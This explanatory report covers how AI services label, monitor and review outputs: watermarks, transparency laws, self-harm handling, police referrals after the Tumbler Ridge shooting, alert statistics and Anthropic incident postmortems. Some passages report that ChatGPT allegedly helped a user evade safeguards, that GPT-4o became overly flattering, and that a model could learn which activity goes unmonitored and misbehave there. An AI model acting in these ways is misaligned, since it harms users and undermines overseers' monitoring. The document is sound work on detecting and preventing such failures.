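Small differences in wording can change how much people rely on an answer. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Such wording helps only if the system is more often wrong when it hedges. If it hedges every answer, readers will either distrust the correct ones or stop noticing the hedges.

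Labels that disclose AI authorship have mixed effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate a headline as less accurate, even when it was true and even when a person had written it. This effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". But labels made no such difference when Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed AI-written policy arguments to 1,601 Americans. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labelling them as AI-written did not reduce this. The two results may be compatible, since readers can weigh an argument whoever wrote it but usually have to take a headline on trust.

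Labelling only some content can also mislead people about the rest. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. A fact check that marks doubtful claims in an answer could likewise make the false claims it misses seem more accurate.

People may also ignore warnings that appear too often. A 2006 review of hospital prescribing software found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of its drug-safety alerts. In the teen tests, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the organisation's clinical advisers thought none of them needed one. A teenager who sees a helpline number that often may not read it when they need it.

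### Labels, content credentials and watermarks

A visible label informs readers directly. Two other kinds of mark are meant for software, and readers learn of them only if an app or website displays the result.

Content credentials are a signed record, attached to a file, of the tool that made the file and any later edits. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the record. But a screenshot doesn't copy the record, and many websites remove it on upload, so a file without credentials may still have come from an AI system.

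A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In a text watermarking scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key to sort the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" lists at every step, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. If the lists are equal in size, 200 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 100 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 is 4.2 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in roughly one of every 90,000 unwatermarked texts.

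Google uses a different scheme, SynthID, in its Gemini chatbot. In a live experiment on 20 million responses, Google found no significant drop in users' ratings. All such schemes work poorly on code and short factual answers, where the model has little choice of words. Thorough paraphrasing can also remove the pattern.

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, require some of these marks. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. EU legislators agreed in May to give providers of systems already on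 the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

California's AI Transparency Act also takes effect on 2 August 2026 and covers services with more than a million monthly users. These services must put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The Act does not cover text, such as a chatbot's essay, which must carry a machine-readable mark in Europe.

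A separate California law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for handling suicidal thoughts, including referring users to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must give a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break.

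### Self-harm

A suicidal user is a hard case for every action in the table. A full answer might supply a method, but a flat refusal may end the only conversation the person is having about their suicidal thoughts. There are also far too many such users for human reviewers to check every case. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For a service with a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people.

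When a conversation involves self-harm, the usual approach is to withhold the method and keep talking. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that ChatGPT offers local crisis resources, encourages people to contact professionals or those close to them, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases. It can also switch to a model better at such conversations. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* describes an OpenAI policy under which threats to others go to human reviewers, and possibly to the police, while self-harm flags lead to support resources.

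The best-known lawsuit shows how this approach can fail even when the check works. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. In a complaint filed that August, his parents alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that no one intervened. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, because a system can keep advising a user to seek help without escalating. His mother, Maria Raine, told NBC News that ChatGPT "doesn't do anything", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

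OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including alerts to parents who had linked their account to their child's. In August 2026 it launched a teen version of ChatGPT, and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) promised further alerts about eating disorders. Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so it could repeat the prompts after the launch. Its clinical advisers judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource.

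| Responses to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a resource of any kind | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |
| Suggested telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77 to 74 per cent amounts to about six responses and may be due to chance. The changes on particular subjects were much larger. Hotline referrals fell from 63 to 3 per cent on depression prompts and from 88 to 77 per cent on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 per cent on substance use. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the changes. The clinicians thought much of the advice was sound, and in some areas better than before.

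The alerts to parents did worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Over weeks of other testing, the parent accounts received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of the disclosure. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

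OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, which weakens the result, but accounts linked for longer produced no alerts either. A family would also be unlikely to know about the delay, because OpenAI mentioned it on its help page only after reviewing the draft.

Faster, more sensitive alerts would not always protect the child. One test persona, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. A system that sent alerts based on severity alone would have notified him. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at such cases, and parents receive only the information they need to support their child. Review takes time, though, and Common Sense Media reports that some mental-health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15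 minutes of a similar disclosure.

Alerts also can't reach parents who haven't linked an account, or whose child is registered as an adult. OpenAI tries to estimate users' ages from their behaviour. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talking about middle school, locker combinations and puberty. ChatGPT acknowledged in its answers that the user was 13, but the teen protections never turned on, apparently because the system that sets them didn't act on this evidence.

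OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adult users would be able to name a trusted contact, who might be notified if the user seemed to need support. Feedbagel's *OpenAI Scans ChatGPT Conversations and Reports Threats to Law Enforcement* lists the feature as launched. Users choose the contact in advance, which avoids the problem of notifying an abusive parent, but isolated people may have nobody to name.

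### How reviewers handle flagged conversations

Automated systems at OpenAI pass flagged accounts and conversations to trained reviewers, who read the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. A reviewer can dismiss the case, act on a policy violation, or escalate it to a smaller team that assesses the danger against structured criteria. If that team finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

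Reviewers' time is limited, so the order of the queue matters. If a service raises 5,000 flags a day and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 60 people about seven hours each. A first-come, first-served queue could leave a threat to act tomorrow behind hundreds of crude jokes. It is better to sort flags by severity, confidence and any mention of a date, and to set a time limit for reviewing the most serious ones.

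A service can estimate how many cases its reviewers wrongly dismiss by giving a random sample of dismissed cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict. If reviewers dismissed 10,000 cases last month and the second reviewer would have escalated 2 of a sample of 200, about 100 of the 10,000 may need another look. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two cases.

Context can change a reviewer's verdict in either direction. "I'll do it at the school on Friday" may refer to a bake sale, a scene in a novel or an attack, and the previous ten messages will often show which. But each extra message a reviewer reads intrudes further on someone who is probably innocent. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems. A sensible refinement would be to show reviewers a short excerpt first and require them to record a reason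 for opening more.

When OpenAI finds a serious violation, it aims to disable the account immediately, ban the user's other accounts and detect attempts to open new ones. Users can appeal, and someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal, because the first reviewer has a reason to defend the ban. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the share of bans that were wrong, because many wrongly banned users never appeal. Other companies also report users to outsiders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted and notes that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

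### The Tumbler Ridge account

Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The suspect also died. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

The automated system flagged messages describing gun violence, written over several days, and sent them to staff. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and that management decided against it. OpenAI says reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral at the time. The plaintiffs in a California lawsuit allege that OpenAI rejected two internal recommendations to refer the account, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT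 Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

The ban didn't keep the suspect off ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter of 26 February that the company had found a second account only after the suspect's name became public. He wrote that OpenAI would set up a direct contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

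OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals "several months" before the letter, apparently before the shooting. A case could now qualify even if the user hadn't discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. But nothing in the letter suggests that OpenAI applied them to accounts it had already banned. A company that changes its threshold for danger to life should review the cases that fell just short of the old one.

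Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026). In September, the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California. The province says one telephone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Its case relies on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI to account (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*).

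Outsiders have had trouble judging OpenAI's decision because they haven't seen the full conversations. British Columbia's attorney general complained in September that OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In a December court filing, the plaintiffs went beyond earlier complaints about the missing call and alleged that ChatGPT engaged with the teenager's violent fantasies and helped her evade safeguards (Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit details ChatGPT conversations before Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No court has tested this claim, but if it is true, the output checks failed as well as the referral process.

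On 30 October, OpenAI announced further restrictions that will let ChatGPT end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause accounts after several such chats (Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026)). ChatGPT will also give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks, even if the information is available elsewhere (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026)). Ending a chat stops ChatGPT from giving the user further help with a plan, but it also stops ChatGPT from trying to calm the user down.

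### Should companies refer more users to the police?

The main argument for a lower threshold is that a miss could mean eight deaths, so by the rule in the section on thresholds, even a small probability justifies a visit from the police. The police can also combine a referral with information the company doesn't have. After the shooting, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said officers had been to the suspect's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized firearms there that were later returned. Violent messages that looked like fantasy to a reviewer in California might have looked different to an officer who knew this.

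The same history weakens the claim that one call would have prevented the attack, since the police already knew about the suspect and had not stopped it. A call would have given them another chance to intervene, but nobody can say how likely they were to succeed.

Imminence is also a doubtful requirement. The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer could have been right in June that no attack was imminent and still have made a disastrous decision. OpenAI's new criteria accept more kinds of evidence but still refer to "imminent and credible" risk. A ban alone can make matters worse, because the company can no longer monitor the user while the danger remains.

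The strongest argument against a lower threshold is the number of innocent people it would affect. Suppose 10,000 accounts reach detailed review in three months, and 5 of the users would go on to attack someone. A strict threshold would result in 200 police referrals, including 3 of the 5 attackers. A looser one would result in 2,000, including 4 of them. The extra 1,800 referrals would therefore include one more attacker and 1,799 people who would not have attacked anyone, such as novelists, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts. An armed police visit to someone in a mental-health crisis can end in a death. The police would also have ten times as many reports to read, and might take each less seriously.

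O'Leary describes referrals as a balance between public safety and the privacy of the vast majority who use ChatGPT responsibly. But privacy matters for safety too, because if people expect mentioning a violent thought to lead to a police referral, some will stop mentioning such thoughts to a chatbot that might have talked them out of acting. Errors may also affect some groups more than others, since toxicity scorers have rated African American English as more toxic than equivalent standard English.

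A better policy would probably relax the requirement that a threat be imminent but keep a high standard for credibility. Companies should report a user who describes a real school, a real grievance and access to a gun, even if the user gives no date for an attack. Less urgent cases could go to threat assessment specialists, who can speak to a school or a family before anyone sends police. Eby wants a national threshold for such reports, which would at least stop each company from setting its own in private.

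Nobody outside the companies can yet quantify this trade-off. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. The company plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027. The most useful information would be how many accounts its reviewers examined, how many they nearly referred, and what the police found when they followed up.

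## Monitoring the live system and raising alerts

Reviewers see one conversation at a time, and mostly conversations that a check has flagged. They can't tell from these how much the check misses or whether it runs on all the traffic it should cover. To find out, the deployer needs a record of every response and statistics for the whole service.

### What to record and measure

Suppose the shop's assistant starts promising free return postage one Tuesday afternoon. An engineer will want to know what changed around lunchtime, so the log entry for each response should contain:

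- the versions of the model, its instructions, the user's app and each check, along with the thresholds in use
- the settings for the request, such as how long the model may reason, and the server that handled it
- each check's score and verdict, and what the system did next
- the delay that each check added, and any errors.

The log needs to show whether each check flagged a response, passed it or did not run. If the log holds only flags, a response that passed looks the same as one that no check examined. Checks can crash or time out, so the deployer has to decide beforehand whether the system will then release the response or withhold it. Releasing it is reasonable if the question is about household appliances, but not if it is about pathogens. In either case, the deployer should record the response as unchecked.

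The main figures to calculate are these:

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flags ÷ responses checked | It falls when violations fall, but also when the check breaks |
| False positives | Harmless responses in a reviewed sample of flags | Reviewers make mistakes too |
| Audited misses | Violations in a reviewed sample of unflagged responses | A small sample may contain none |
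| Complaints | Reports and appeals ÷ responses | Most people with a bad answer don't complain |
| Coverage | Responses with a verdict ÷ responses released | A high total can hide a route with no checks |

Complaints are useful mainly for showing change over time. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and overturned 1,700 of the bans. That 3.3 per cent success rate is a poor guide to how many bans were wrong, but a jump to 10 per cent would suggest that something had changed.

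To measure coverage, the deployer should count released responses with a separate system, such as the one that bills customers, because a check's own log can't contain traffic that never reached the check. The deployer also has to break coverage down by route. If a service releases 10 million responses and 100,000 of them go through a testing route with no checks, overall coverage is 99 per cent, and the missing 1 per cent could be mistaken for ordinary timeouts. A breakdown by route would show that the testing route has zero coverage.

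### Finding what the checks missed

Violations that a safety check misses are hard to count because they are mixed in with millions of other unflagged responses. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 from 10 million unflagged responses and find no violations. When a random sample of *n* items contains no violations, the true rate is very probably below 3 ÷ *n*. Here that limit is 0.03 per cent, so the check may still have missed as many as 3,000 violations.

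Targeted sampling looks where misses are more likely, such as among responses that scored just below the threshold. To estimate the total, the deployer divides the violations found in each group by the share of the group that reviewers read:

| Group of unflagged responses | Size | Share read | Violations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 10% | 6 | 60 |
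| Reported by users | 2,000 | 100% | 15 | 15 |
| All others | 9,898,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 3,000 |

The best estimate is 75 misses. A deployer that skipped the division would have 21 violations in 21,898 responses, which would seem to imply about 9,600 in 10 million. The targeted groups supply most of the examples engineers need to repair the check, but only the random sample could contain a kind of failure nobody thought to look for.

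Anthropic combines both methods to monitor the behaviour of the Claude models its own staff use. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the rates in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In the most common coding tools, one monitor checks a quarter of the exchanges in which the model might take an action with real consequences. It also checks 0.2 per cent of other internal requests that show signs of tool use and, less consistently, 0.02 per cent of everything. A second stage filters out common false positives, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week.

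According to Mowshowitz, the second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the true positives. Mowshowitz also objects that the system leaves some kinds of activity unmonitored, because a model could learn which ones and misbehave there. A very low sampling rate is useful only for finding common faults. If 10,000 exchanges share a fault, a 0.02 per cent sample will contain about two of them, with a 14 per cent chance of containing none.

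### Sending test cases continuously

The deployer can also test a check directly. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay about monitors that fail silently, recommends regularly feeding each check an input it must flag and treating the check as broken if it doesn't.

An output check is best tested by storing a response that breaks the policy and inserting it where the model's answer enters the check. A harmful prompt is a poor test because the model will probably refuse, and the check will rightly pass the refusal. The test must take the same route as customers' traffic, because if the software recognises test traffic by a label and handles it differently, the test shows only that the test route works. Inserting a few harmless borderline responses, such as the nurse's answer about paracetamol, will show whether the check has started to over-block.

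Fixed questions with known answers can test the model's quality in the same way, but detecting rare faults takes many questions. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests at random, 100 test questions have a 55 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. Raising the chance to 99 per cent takes about 600 questions.

### Deciding when to raise an alert

Suppose an automated judge grades 5,000 randomly sampled responses an hour and normally finds defects in 0.2 per cent of them. The deployer then expects 10 defects an hour, but chance makes the count vary. If defects occur independently, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected count of *λ*, the probability of exactly *k* defects is

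P(*k*) = *e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

An alert set at 20 or more defects will go off by chance in about 0.35 per cent of hours, or once every 12 days. If the defect rate doubles, the expected count rises to 20 and the alert goes off in about 53 per cent of hours. It then has a 95 per cent chance of going off at least once in the first four hours.

The total can hide a fault that affects only one group, so deployers also divide traffic into slices, such as by language, app version or server type. With 200 slices, each with 5,000 samples an hour, the system makes 4,800 comparisons a day, and about 17 of them will raise a false alarm. Engineers who get 17 false alarms a day will soon stop reading them. Raising the threshold to 25 would cut false alarms to about one every four days, but a doubled defect rate would then trigger the alert in only 16 per cent of hours.

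A longer window is often the better remedy, because chance variation is smaller relative to a larger count:

| Window | Expected defects | Alert at | False alarms a day (200 slices) | Chance of an alert if the rate doubles | Chance if the rate rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 20 | 17 | 53% | 12% |
| 4 hours | 40 | 60 | 2 | 99% | 52% |
| 24 hours | 240 | 290 | 0.2 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

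The daily window rarely raises false alarms and detects fairly small changes, but a serious fault could run for most of a day before triggering an alert. A sensible deployer uses at least two windows, a short one with a high threshold to catch sudden, serious faults and a long one to catch small, persistent rises.

Sampling limits this monitoring. If the 200 slices shared 5,000 samples an hour, each would get 25 and would take more than eight days to collect 10 defects at the normal rate.

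Real defects are also less regular than the formula assumes. One user may retry the same failing request thirty times, and traffic on a Sunday night differs from traffic on a Monday morning. Both cause more false alarms. The deployer can compare each count with the same hour in previous weeks and base its thresholds on how much those counts varied.

An unusually low count should also trigger an alert. When 10 defects are expected per hour, an hour with none should happen by chance only about once in 22,000 hours, so it is much more likely that the judge has stopped working.

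### Releasing changes gradually

Quality often changes suddenly because the deployer has changed something. A gradual rollout limits the damage by giving a new version to perhaps 1 per cent of users (whom engineers call a canary), then 10 per cent, then half, then everyone. A new check can go through a shadow deployment before the rollout, as Anthropic's probe-based cascade did.

How long each stage should last depends on how many responses the deployer can grade. In the example above, an hour of 5,000 samples gives about 10 defects for a good version and 20 for one with twice the defect rate, and these counts are easy to confuse. Four hours give about 40 and 80, which are easy to tell apart. If the canary group supplies only 500 samples an hour, collecting the same number takes 40 hours. The deployer should compare the canary group with users who have the old version during the same hours,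 so that a busy evening isn't mistaken for a fault.

It is usually best to assign each user, rather than each request, to a version, because a conversation that switches versions halfway through provides little evidence about either. The disadvantage is that the users assigned to a worse version get all of its bad answers.

If the new version is worse, the deployer rolls back to the old one, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. This is quick only if the old version is still ready to run. The deployer should roll back the model, its instructions and the checks' thresholds together, since a threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for another. Rolling back doesn't reverse actions the assistant has already taken, such as paying a refund.

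### The limits that privacy puts on logs

Detailed logs are a privacy risk, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A deployer can reduce the risk by keeping versions, verdicts and delays for a long time but deleting the text much sooner. The remaining data is enough to calculate coverage, flag rates and errors, but a person or program has to read the text to find a new kind of bad answer.

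One compromise is to let an automated judge read the text inside a restricted system and store only the grade it gives. Another is to let engineers read a conversation only when the user has reported it. Anthropic's rules resemble the second approach, and they made it harder for the company to find three faults in 2025.

### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes faults in the software that runs its Claude models; the models themselves had not changed.

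| Fault | Began | Ended | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Fix deployed on 4 September, and complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Faulty selection of tokens | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

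The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers caused many more requests to be misrouted. Amazon's service was much less affected, with misrouting peaking at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and Google's was hardly affected.

About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of requests that were misrouted was much lower, because each user sends many. If 1 per cent of requests were misrouted at random, a user who sent 36 would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one error. The actual errors were not random, because a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before. Some users therefore got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

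The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who asked a question in English found a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third fault's history began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token because different steps of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision. Engineers added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only in certain configurations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

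As usual, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, its engineers made spot checks, and new versions went to canary groups first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may still record a pass. The evaluations were also too noisy to show small changes. Privacy controls kept engineers from looking at most of the bad responses, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms.

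Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

The alert example suggests why the early stage was so hard to see. Suppose one misdirected request in ten led to an answer that the judge would mark as defective. If 0.8 per cent of requests were misdirected, a sample of 5,000 would include 40 of them, adding 4 defects to the usual 10. The hourly alert would go off in only 8 per cent of hours, but the 24-hour alert would go off on about 99 per cent of days. A simpler method would be to log each request's length and the type of server that handled it, which would show short requests on long-input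 servers without judging any answers.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, a similar pattern of complaints had different causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect the programming interface that other companies build on. Anthropic did not publish what share of traffic any of the changes affected.

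| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Some users had waited so long for Claude to finish reasoning that the program seemed to have frozen, and internal tests suggested that a lower setting would be much faster and only slightly less capable. The tests may well have been accurate, but users valued the lost capability more than Anthropic had expected, and no benchmark could have measured how much they valued it.

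The second was a programming error. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. The error got through human and automated code review and several kinds of test, in part because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's engineers, who took more than a week to find the cause.

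This error had an effect that was easier to measure than forgetfulness. Each deletion stopped the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. An alert that compared the usage of resumed sessions with the previous week's might have found the fault without judging code quality.

The third change was an instruction for Claude to use at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations with individual instructions removed, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus models. They reversed the change within days of its release.

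Anthropic says users made it possible to find the faults by sending reports through the tool's feedback command or posting examples that others could reproduce. After the 2025 episode, it had promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on production systems. These evidently did not cover the new problems, which were in the product built around the model. It has now promised longer trial periods, more gradual rollouts and a full set of evaluations for each change to Claude Code's instructions. More of its staff will also use the version customers have.

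The two postmortems are a biased sample that makes users look better than monitoring at detecting faults, since companies rarely publish accounts of faults that a canary group caught in an hour. They do show that faults can pass every internal test and still be obvious to some customers, sometimes for a month. Users can also report only what they can recognise as wrong, so they don't complain when a safety filter is off.

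### Eleven months without a filter

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate the answers for use in training. The company disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

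The cause was a single setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them poorly. Anthropic acknowledges that someone who wanted to build a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people are paid to try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

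Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But this conclusion depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed, and the published accounts give no recall figure. The review also searched only users' messages, not the models' answers. In Karne's tests, monitors that judged only the request often missed harmful requests that were worded more softly.

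The review was possible only because Anthropic still had the conversations. If it had deleted them after 30 days, as a privacy advocate might reasonably have wanted, the review could have covered only one of the eleven months.

The flag count for these platforms could have exposed the gap within days. In the shadow deployment described earlier, Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, most of them probably false positives. The contractors' traffic and the classifiers were different from those in the shadow deployment, so the real number could have been much higher or lower. But even at one flag per million exchanges, there should have been about 133 flags, and the chance of getting none would be practically zero.

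The expected number of flags from correct detections is

flags = responses × coverage × violation rate × recall

and false positives add more. When coverage is zero, both kinds of flag disappear, and the result looks exactly like perfectly behaved users. A deployer therefore shouldn't take a low flag count as good news until it has confirmed that the check ran. On a busy route, a minimum expected count can do this. On a quiet one, where a week without flags would be normal, only coverage figures and test cases can.

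None of this helps with a route that nobody has listed. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its assessment of that period's risk from very low to low. It also now thinks there are more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz similarly concludes that people who get past a classifier may well have found a way around it rather than a clever prompt that fools it.

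*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes another silent failure. Filters were supposed to exclude from Claude's training data a set of published conversations in which a model fakes obedience, but someone had misconfigured them, and the conversations got through for several generations of models. Engineers discovered the error only when they investigated odd behaviour in a new model.

The essay's main recommendation is to give blocking and logging separate switches, so that when blocking is off, the system still records what it would have blocked. It also suggests that an independent service issue a receipt for each request before it goes ahead, and that software compare the receipts with the checks' records to find gaps, meaning requests with a receipt but no verdict. This adds some complexity, but much less than reviewing 133 million exchanges.

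### From an alert to a review

If the four-hour alert goes off with 71 defects in the shop's French conversations instead of the usual 40, someone first has to confirm that the problem is real. They can read a few dozen of the responses, run the same requests again, and check what changed that morning. They should also test the judge, because a new version can raise the defect count even if the answers are no worse.

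If the answers really are worse, the next step is to contain the damage, even before anyone understands the cause. For example, the shop could send French conversations to an older model or to human staff. Speed matters most when people gain access they shouldn't have. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, a powerful model that had been reachable for about two weeks without biological classifiers that could block a response. The Next Web reports that the company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

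The shop would then roll back the most likely change and check whether the defect count returns to normal. If several changes went out together, it may have to roll them all back and reintroduce them one at a time. In 2025, Anthropic rolled back the token-selection change on Sonnet 4 although it had been unable to reproduce the fault there.

Users need to know what happened, especially developers who might otherwise spend weeks looking for the fault in their own code. The first notice is often incomplete. *9th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes an early notice from Anthropic that listed two resolved faults. On 12 September, the company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. The full account of three faults followed on 17 September. Correcting a notice in public is a little embarrassing, but waiting for certainty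 would have left customers without an explanation for another week.

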